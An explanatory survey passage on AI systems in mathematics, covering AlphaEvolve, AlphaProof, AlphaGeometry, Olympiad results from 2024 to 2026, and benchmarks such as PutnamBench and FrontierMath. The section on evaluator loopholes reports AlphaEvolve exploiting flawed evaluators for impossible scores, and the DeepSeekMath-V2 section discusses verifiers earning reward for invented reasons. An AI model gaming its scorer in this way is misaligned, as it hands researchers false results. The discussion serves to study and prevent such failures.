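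The last of these recipes contains more than 200,000 lists of numbers, but a program only a few lines long generates it. Searching through short programs favors objects with a lot of structure, which the best objects often have.

### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

FunSearch rewrote a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines. It uses stronger language models, needs thousands of suggestions instead of millions, and can spend hours evaluating one program. Users can add advice or research papers to the prompt.

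For many problems, AlphaEvolve looks for a program that searches for the object rather than one that builds it directly. Each program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time to improve it, for example 1,000 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can thus start a fast search through millions of candidates. Early programs tend to make large changes to the object, and later ones tend to fine-tune it.

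AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices (square or rectangular tables of numbers). For 2×2 matrices the usual method takes eight, two for each entry of the product, such as a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. It gets the same entry by adding a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. This also takes two multiplications, but the method uses each of these products again in another entry.

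A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the standard 64. The entries can themselves be blocks of any size, and large blocks take much longer to multiply than to add, so saving one multiplication speeds up the method for all large matrices. The time for n×n matrices grows roughly as n^2.807 with 49 multiplications and as n^2.792 with 48.

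In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning to find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, the record for methods that also work on blocks of larger matrices remained 49. AlphaEvolve later found one that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimization program and rewrote it to search better for ways to multiply matrices. The evaluator scored each version of the program by the fewest multiplications it reached and by how often it reached that number from random starting points. To make sure each multiplication method was exact, the evaluator rounded its coefficients to whole or half numbers before checking it. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes.

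The 48-multiplication method used complex numbers even when the matrices had none, but mathematicians soon improved it. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) found an equivalent method without complex numbers. They used the fact that inserting a matrix and its inverse between two factors leaves the product unchanged but changes the method's coefficients. A suitable choice of matrices made all the coefficients fractions, and the resulting method works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, so AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a version that needs only 204 other operations, such as additions, besides the 48 multiplications.

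### Results on 67 problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best object known in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the prominent mathematician Terence Tao, reported on a larger set of 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Mathematicians had already solved some of these problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best results known in most cases, improved several and fell short in others.

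Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements were tiny. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593, while the upper bound is 868. Other gains were larger, such as for a constant in an inequality about functions, which is at most 1. A quick experiment raised the lower bound on this constant from 0.889 to 0.896. Two mathematicians independently reached 0.902 by another method, and AlphaEvolve reached 0.961 after several more hours.

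AlphaEvolve did much better with expert advice. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} covers 1 to 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible. For this example it is 16/6, or about 2.667, and the record was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record by itself, but it reached 2.6390 once the researchers gave it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set. In another problem, it found better constructions after the researchers told it only that one existed and how large it was.

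Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, and on one easy problem a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model beat the published record. But according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve could sometimes find a general rule instead of a single object when the researchers scored each program on many problem sizes at once. One such problem was to make a Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions that works for infinitely many finite number systems. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard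 for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The new constructions were only slightly smaller than known ones.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

In construction search, an evaluator checks candidate constructions as the kernel checks formal proofs, but someone has to write a new evaluator for each problem. If it contains a mistake, the search is likely to produce programs that exploit it, because those programs get high scores and become the basis for new ones.

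This happened in the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, which was to find a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible. The evaluator only approximated integrals, and AlphaEvolve kept proposing highly irregular functions for which the approximation was badly wrong, so they received impossibly high scores. Similar trouble arose when an evaluator checked a condition at only some points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at 1,000 evenly spaced points, a function that dips below zero between them will pass.

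A false score just above the old record would be harder to notice than an impossible one, because it would look like a success. The best way to prevent false scores is to allow only objects that a program can evaluate exactly. For later problems about functions, the researchers used step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals. For kissing numbers, where the computer's rounding errors were unavoidable, they proved that a nearly perfect arrangement could be turned into an exact one.

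### What a search for objects cannot settle

A score must be informative as well as correct. The kissing-number evaluator added up how much the spheres overlapped, so AlphaEvolve's score showed whether a change had brought the arrangement closer to a valid one. A score of only "valid" or "invalid" would not have shown which invalid arrangements were closer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside the scope of FunSearch because it is unclear how to score a proof that is partly right.

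Some questions also cannot be answered by finding an example. The 512-point cap set proves that the largest cap set in dimension eight has at least 512 points, but proving that none has 513 requires an argument about every possible set. One counterexample can disprove a general claim, and in 2026 AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But if such a claim is true, searching for counterexamples will not prove it.

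Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve worked best on problems that were already within reach but where nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. Ju and Dong note that these systems do not develop the concepts that connect different areas of mathematics. Mathematicians disagree about whether finding an object counts as discovery, but people have built theory on the objects these systems found. Two of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired new papers by Tao.

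The method soon became widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. A bigger change came in 2026, when AI no longer needed a score to make progress on open problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models had resolved many of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Automatic scoring is still convenient for testing such models, and the paper presents problems whose answers a program can check without a formal proof.

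## Reinforcement learning and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2024–2026

AlphaEvolve needed an evaluator that could score every attempt. Contest problems usually ask for a proof, which is harder to score. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, became the main public test of whether AI could write proofs. The best AI score rose from 28 of 42 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026.

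### Why the Olympiad became a target

On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and each written proof earns up to seven points. The problems require little knowledge beyond school mathematics, but only about 8 percent of contestants win gold. Many winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, once competed. The contest suits AI developers because the problems are new each year, so a model cannot have memorized the solutions, and because developers can compare its score with those of human contestants.

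An Olympiad gold medal was long a distant goal for AI. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the interviewer recalls seeing it on OpenAI's 2021 investor slides. That year Alexander Wei, who later led OpenAI's Olympiad team, forecast that AI would solve 30 percent of MATH, a collection of much easier problems, by July 2025.

### How AlphaProof learned

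AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that came close to gold in 2024, writes its proofs in Lean. Its developers published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. With the figures that Ju and Dong give, the training went as follows:

1. Train a language model with three billion parameters on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), then on 300,000 examples of a goal and the tactic that came next.
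2. Have a version of Google's Gemini model translate about one million informal problems into Lean in several different ways, to produce 80 million formal statements.
3. Search for a proof or a disproof of these statements.
4. Train the model on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts, and return to step 3.

The last two steps resemble expert iteration on a very large scale. Wu and colleagues had already shown that mistranslated problems are useful for practice unless the mistake makes them impossible to prove. AlphaProof could learn even from many of the unprovable ones, because a disproof of a false statement is also a proof.

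Like HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's search. HyperTree Proof Search multiplies the values of subgoals, whereas AlphaProof passes back only the result for the hardest subgoal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the developer Julian Schrittwieser. Multiplying can make a good tactic look doubtful when it leaves many easy subgoals. For example, five subgoals with a value of 0.9 each have a product of only 0.59.

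### Training on one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem, tried to prove them, and trained on its successes until it could solve the original. In the Lean community's *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* (2024), Jason Rute argued that this training was probably a powerful ingredient, since independent searches are wasteful because each one starts without the results of the others.

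Problem 2 of 2024 shows how a variation can help. It asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n increases. An easy variation would be to fix b = 1, so that the second number is a + 1. For odd n, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, so the greatest common divisor is a + 1. For even n, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. It can therefore stop changing only if a = 1.

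The full problem can also be solved by comparing a strange-looking choice of n with the next one, but the number to divide by is ab + 1. It shares no factor with a or b, so the remainders of aⁿ and bⁿ on division by ab + 1 repeat in a cycle and regularly return to 1 together. Take an n just before both return to 1. Then a × aⁿ has remainder 1, and so does a × (−b), because −ab = 1 − (ab + 1). Since a shares no factor with ab + 1, it can be cancelled, so aⁿ and −b have the same remainder and ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. By symmetry it also divides bⁿ + a. If the greatest common divisor has stopped changing, ab + 1 must still divide both numbers at the next n, where aⁿ and bⁿ have remainder 1. It therefore divides both b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only if a = b = 1.

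AlphaProof found essentially this proof, according to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a 2025 blog post that examines its solutions. Oddly, it first proved what would follow if ab + 1 divided the greatest common divisor, and only then proved that it does. The blogger also tried o4-mini-high, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which failed in about a dozen attempts but wrote a valid informal proof after a hint to consider ab + 1.

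### The 2024 result

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs and gave all four full marks, for a total of 28 points, one short of gold.

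The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. Staff at Google DeepMind translated the problems into formal language by hand because automatic translations were unreliable. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, although they solved one within minutes.

Some problems ask for a number as well as a proof. For these, Gemini suggested about 100 possible answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each. AlphaProof made no progress on Problem 5, which asks how many attempts a snail needs to guarantee that it crosses a grid with hidden monsters. The answer is three. The staff needed more than a day just to state the problem in Lean, which had no convenient way to describe a strategy.

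AlphaProof solved Problem 6, which is about functions that satisfy one of two equations for every pair of inputs. Only five students solved it. *AlphaProof and the IMO* describes the proof as a laborious check of a long list of cases, without any of the general facts about the function that human solutions establish along the way.

### AlphaGeometry's division of labor

Geometry proofs often depend on adding a point that the problem does not mention. Suppose sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint D of BC splits the triangle into ABD and ACD. Their corresponding sides are equal, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

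AlphaGeometry proves geometry theorems with two programs. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules until it can deduce nothing more about the diagram. If it hasn't proved the goal by then, a language model suggests a new point to add, and the engine runs again. Because the engine makes every deduction, a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't introduce errors into the proof.

There were too few human proofs to train the language model, so the developers generated artificial ones. They started from random diagrams, had the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the points its proof used. They then took the points that were needed for the proof but absent from the conclusion as examples of useful additions.

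AlphaGeometry 2 has a faster engine than the first version and runs several searches that share results. It could solve 83 percent of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53 percent. It solved Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement, after adding one point that created several pairs of similar triangles. The language model may not be essential, since Ju and Dong's HAGeo also performs at gold-medal level and uses hand-written rules to add points such as midpoints and intersections.

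### Informal proofs in 2025

At the 2025 Olympiad, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the official problem statements and wrote informal proofs within the students' time limit, without any translation into Lean.

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that Google's model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them. Google trained it with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and proofs, and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems, along with general hints about the IMO. OpenAI disclosed less. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying the model was not built for the IMO, used no tools, and could think for hours. They credited new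 general-purpose methods for training models on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

IMO graders found most of Google's proofs easy to follow, while OpenAI's were written in clipped fragments such as "So cannot. So indeed". A participant in the discussion of *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* read several proofs from both companies and still thought they were complete solutions.

### The dispute over grading and timing

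vEnhance (2025), who has been an IMO coordinator, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that coordinators grade students' work against a marking scheme that the organizers fix before the exam. The coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria. OpenAI instead hired three former IMO medalists, who graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score.

In June 2025, Joseph Myers wrote in a Lean community (2025) discussion that a proper test required grading by coordinators who had graded students on the same problems, and that a system making several attempts should choose for itself which to submit. Google's test met the first condition, but OpenAI's did not. The official grading covered only the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could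 not validate the methods, including the amount of computing used.

Terence Tao explained that Olympiad results depend on the method used to obtain them. For example, a team of students would do much better if they had several days, if their leader rewrote the problems in a more convenient form, or if they could work together and submit only their best solution. They would look better still if they could withdraw silently after a bad result. AlphaProof had advantages close to the extra time and rewritten problems in 2024. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method had not been disclosed in advance.

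OpenAI announced its score on Saturday, July 19, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google announced its own on Monday. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the IMO's board had asked all AI companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had spoken to one board member, who asked it only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had done so. OpenAI had earlier declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest and, according to Brown, had never been offered a natural-language version.

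*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by an attendee, objects that the students deserved more than an hour of attention. It also says that employees of another AI company brought laptops to the celebratory dinner and asked graders to mark their model's work on the spot. These complaints are about conduct and do not affect the proofs.

### Training a model to check its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, shows one way to train a model on informal proofs without teaching it to fool its grader. According to MiniMax's *MaxProof*, it was the first open-source model to reach gold-medal level. Its training had four parts:

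1. Experts grade proofs written by a model. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0.
2. A verifier learns to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's grade.
3. A second checker judges whether the faults on the list are real. Without it, the verifier could earn its reward by giving the right grade for invented reasons.
4. A proof writer learns from the verifier's grades. It also has to grade its own proof, and part of its reward depends on how accurate that grade is.

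About three quarters of the writer's reward is for the proof and one quarter is for the self-assessment. A worthless proof scores 0 if the writer rates it as perfect and about 0.25 if the writer rates it as worthless. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment scores 1. The writer therefore scores best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

As the proof-writing model improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples. DeepSeek had the verifier examine each new proof many times and checked whether the faults it reported were real. If enough checks confirmed a fault, the proof got a low grade without any expert reading it. This costs less than expert grading, but every judge is a model, and a mistake they all miss can still earn a reward.

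Self-checking also helps after training. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes a test in which models already on the market each wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked one by judging them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The testers said this improved the results considerably. OpenAI's gold-winning model submitted nothing for Problem 6 because, Wei said, it could tell that it had no correct solution.

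### Lemmas and error messages

Other developers stayed with Lean and changed how models wrote formal proofs. Draft, Sketch, and Prove had used a language model to break a proof into smaller claims, and several systems of 2025 went further with this idea. The final step of Problem 2 above might start as the following sketch, in which `∣` means "divides", `have` introduces a lemma, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof:

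```
theorem last_step (a b : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (h : a * b + 1 ∣ b + 1) : a = 1 := by
  have h1 : a * b + 1 ≤ b + 1 := sorry
  have h2 : a * b ≤ b := sorry
  sorry
```

A prover can now work on each gap separately. For the first, it might try `Nat.le_of_dvd h`, which applies the theorem that a divisor is no larger than the number it divides. Lean rejects this because the theorem also requires a proof that b + 1 is positive, since every number divides 0. The error message shows what is missing, and the prover can change the line to `Nat.le_of_dvd (Nat.succ_pos b) h`.

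In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a large general-purpose model writes a proof sketch and a smaller prover fills the gaps. The completed proofs then serve as training data for a model that writes whole proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 focuses on training a model to revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proves lemmas first and keeps them, so if one attempt at the theorem fails, the next can still use them.

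Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, drafts an informal proof as a series of lemmas, translates them into the formal language Lean and tries to prove each one. If some fail, it uses the feedback to revise the lemmas and tries again. The prover may simply have missed a proof, but the lemma may also be false or too big a step, and then only a change of plan helps. A separate program handles geometry.

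Aristotle solved the same five problems from the 2025 Olympiad as the models from Google and OpenAI, but with formal proofs. It later contributed to verified solutions of several Erdős problems.

### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai in July, with 666 students from 117 teams. Seven students had perfect scores. Two Chinese AI models, Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0 from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

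InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited any human help and that the IMO's organizers graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points, the maximum. With so many models getting full marks, the contest can no longer show which is best.

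### From contests to research

There was already disagreement in 2025 about whether Olympiad results predicted research ability. Before that year's contest, Epoch AI warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that even a gold medal might reveal little if the problems happened to need no creativity. Afterwards, it concluded that this was roughly what had happened. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whereas AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before.

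The hardest of the five, Problem 3, concerns functions f for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). The obvious first step is to set b equal to a. Since f(a) divides the second term, it must also divide aᵃ, and similar substitutions lead to the solution. Problem 6, rated 50, was harder. It asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the answer is 2,112, and no language model found even that number.

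Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each model had one chance to submit a proof on each problem, with no program to check it, and made no logical errors in five problems. Brown argued more boldly that AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery, because the methods were general and models were handling ever longer tasks. Wei estimated that the best people need about one minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

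The main objection to Brown's view was that research differs from solving contest problems. A contest problem has a short solution that its authors already know. A researcher may have to find the question, learn a specialized literature and work for months on something that turns out to be false. As late as February 2026, Ju and Dong wrote that AI lacked the depth of reasoning needed for research-level mathematics.

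Brown's forecast held up better. Later in 2026 AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI's general-purpose models resolved many of Erdős's other problems. Epoch AI was still right that the five solved problems of 2025 were poor evidence for such a forecast. How the two language models had solved them was better evidence. Both wrote long, correct proofs without a formal checker. Google gave its model some hints about the IMO, but OpenAI's researchers said they had relied on general-purpose methods.

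## Benchmarks with known answers, from miniF2F to FrontierMath

The Olympiad provides only six new problems a year. To compare models more often, and on more advanced mathematics, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems that any system can attempt at any time. Each benchmark has problems with known answers, written in a standard form, and a method for scoring attempts. Usually a program compares the model's final answer with the stored one, or a proof assistant checks a formal proof. In a few benchmarks, people or other models grade written proofs. The score is normally the percentage of problems solved.

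That percentage has a margin of error. If a model's true success rate is p, its score on n problems has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 38 percent on 48 problems, this is 7 percentage points, so a lead of 7 points over another model could easily be luck. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

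### From word problems to the Putnam Competition

GSM8K and MATH, both from 2021, ask only for final answers. Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark scores, describes GSM8K as 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. MATH has 12,500 problems from school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Language models solved less than 10 percent of MATH when it came out, according to *Soohak* (2026), but the best models now do so well on both benchmarks that the scores hardly distinguish them. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, writes in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly fails one GSM8K question. It is something of a trick question, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too.

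miniF2F, the main test for the earlier provers, consists of 488 formal statements, half for validation and half for testing. Manrique, Xia and Szeider (2026), in *SqueezeBench*, put the best score on the test problems at 29.2 percent in 2021 and 99.6 percent four years later. The second figure means that the prover failed on one problem out of 244.

ProofNet (2023) has 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as analysis and algebra. It was first used mainly to test autoformalization, and the paper's best method translated fewer than one statement in five correctly. Later researchers also used it to test provers. A table on the site Wizwand gives 47.3 percent for LongCat-Flash-Prover with 32 attempts per problem. Developers report ProofNet scores less often than scores on the other benchmarks, so this figure probably understates what current systems can do.

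*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2024) contains hand-written formal versions of problems from the Putnam Competition, the main undergraduate mathematics contest in the United States and Canada, where the median score is typically zero out of 120. According to the slides for *PutnamBench*, it had 640 problems from 1962 to 2023, and no method solved more than 1 percent of them. The collection later grew to 672 problems. A system called Hilbert solved 462 in September 2025, and Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, solved all 672 in August 2026. Manrique and colleagues count four systems that have reported a perfect score.

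### Unequal budgets and faulty statements

PutnamBench scores differed widely in cost. According to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company first let Aleph spend up to $100 on each problem. It then reran Aleph on the unsolved problems with a limit of $300, then $1,000, and gave the last few another $500 each. The average cost was about $74 per problem, but one problem cost $1,469. Aleph would not have had a perfect score with a strict $100 limit.

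The number of attempts is a poor guide to cost. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as solving 47 problems with 1,024 attempts per problem. In a 2026 Lean community discussion, Jason Rute pointed out that some developers count every call to a model as an attempt, while others count a whole run as one attempt even if it makes thousands of calls. As a result, Hilbert and an earlier version of Aleph, which used similar methods and had similarly large budgets, appeared on the leaderboard with very different numbers of attempts.

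Formal benchmarks can also contain statements that do not match the original problems. While working on its proofs, Aleph found 28 such statements in PutnamBench, about 4 percent of the total. Staff at Logical Intelligence checked its corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them.

A small slip can cause such an error. In Lean, dividing natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. Someone who writes 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 without specifying that the numbers are fractions has stated that 0 + 0 = 1, which no prover can prove. Other slips make a problem too easy. If n is a natural number greater than 1, then 1/n rounds down to 0, so the hypothesis 0 < 1/n is false. Any conclusion follows from a false hypothesis, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics, and the kernel would rightly accept its proof.

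### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a much harder test. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it and vetted one another's work. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private so that they do not end up in training data.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025.

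Every problem must have an answer that a program can check. One of the public examples in *Sample Problems in FrontierMath* concerns the order of a number modulo a prime p, which is the smallest positive exponent k for which the number's kth power leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For example, modulo 7 the order of 2 is 3, because 2³ = 8 leaves remainder 1, and the order of 3 is 6. The problem defines a modified version of the order and asks, in effect, what share of primes give 2 a larger order than 3. Finding this share takes a good deal of number theory, but the model only has to give the first six decimal places of the share as a whole number.

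In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short program that must return the answer within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, regardless of the reasoning.

At launch, the best models solved less than 2 percent of the problems. The table shows some later results.

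| Model | Version of FrontierMath | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1 | – | 2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | – | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 2 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 | – | 97.6% |

The Fable 5 scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and the latest score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Version 2 has 41 private problems in Tier 4, so 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 solved problems.

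Part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Fable 5 came from corrections to the benchmark. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked these, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350. Digital Applied (2026) relays Epoch AI's observation that all the scores rose but the models' ranking stayed similar. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with a mistake in its statement. Several models correctly answered the problem as written, with 281718171540, but were marked wrong under version 1 because the stored answer was different.

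The test conditions also changed in November 2025, when Epoch AI increased the token limit tenfold because models kept exceeding it. It reran only some recent models. Luck also affects scores on a test with only 48 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. Across both runs it solved eight different problems, or 17 percent of the test.

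### OpenAI's access and the risk of contamination

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI made this public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for its model o3, far above any earlier result. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the benchmark, and critics asked whether OpenAI could have trained on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied in January 2025 that the organization should have been more open, but its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch AI was holding some back.

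Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the original version of FrontierMath and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that scores on the problems held back from OpenAI did not seem to be public. Epoch AI has since published several of these scores.

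| Model and tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should have done better on the problems in the middle column. They did much worse on those problems in Tier 4. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The held-back sets are small, so these comparisons could miss a modest advantage. OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems, for example by choosing methods that happened to do well on them. But access cannot be the main reason for the high scores of 2026, because Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 88 percent on Tier 4 without it.

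The worry behind the dispute is contamination, which occurs when benchmark problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. Public contests are especially exposed because people post solutions online within hours. In the first MathArena paper, Balunović and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, a US contest that many developers had used as a benchmark.

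Contamination is also a matter of degree. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski, 2026) cites Terence Tao's description of a spectrum, with problems whose solutions are already in the literature at one end. Even if a problem is not in a model's training data, a paper that solves a very similar one may be.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set addresses only one. Another kind occurs during the test run, for example when a model with web access looks up the answer, so the makers of a benchmark cannot rule it out in advance. Epoch AI allows web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not online, whereas MathArena blocks internet access because it takes questions from public papers.

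### Right answers without proofs

A benchmark that checks only final answers can give credit for a guess. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. A model adds up the first few and gets 1, 4, 9 and 16. It guesses that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n² and correctly answers 1,000,000 without proving the pattern. Now suppose the problem is to find the largest number of regions a circle can be cut into by joining every pair of 6 points on its edge. With 1 to 5 points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Guessing that the number keeps doubling gives 32, but the correct answer is 31.

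*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, showed that several models that did well in contests asking only for final answers scored poorly when they had to write proofs. Experts graded complete solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, with up to seven points for each. The first models tested all scored under 5 percent. One common fault was treating a pattern in small cases as a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added soon afterwards, scored about 25 percent.

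Within four months, language models were writing gold-medal solutions at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 US olympiad, according to the conference abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper on MathArena. The weakness that *Proof or Bluff?* exposed lasted about a year.

Language models have been slower to improve as graders. Petrov and colleagues also had two models grade the 2025 solutions, and the models inflated the scores by a factor of up to 20. Current models do much better on narrower grading tasks. MathArena, a platform run mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, uses a model to decide whether two final answers are equivalent. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Benchmarks* that this model was right for 99.65 percent of responses.

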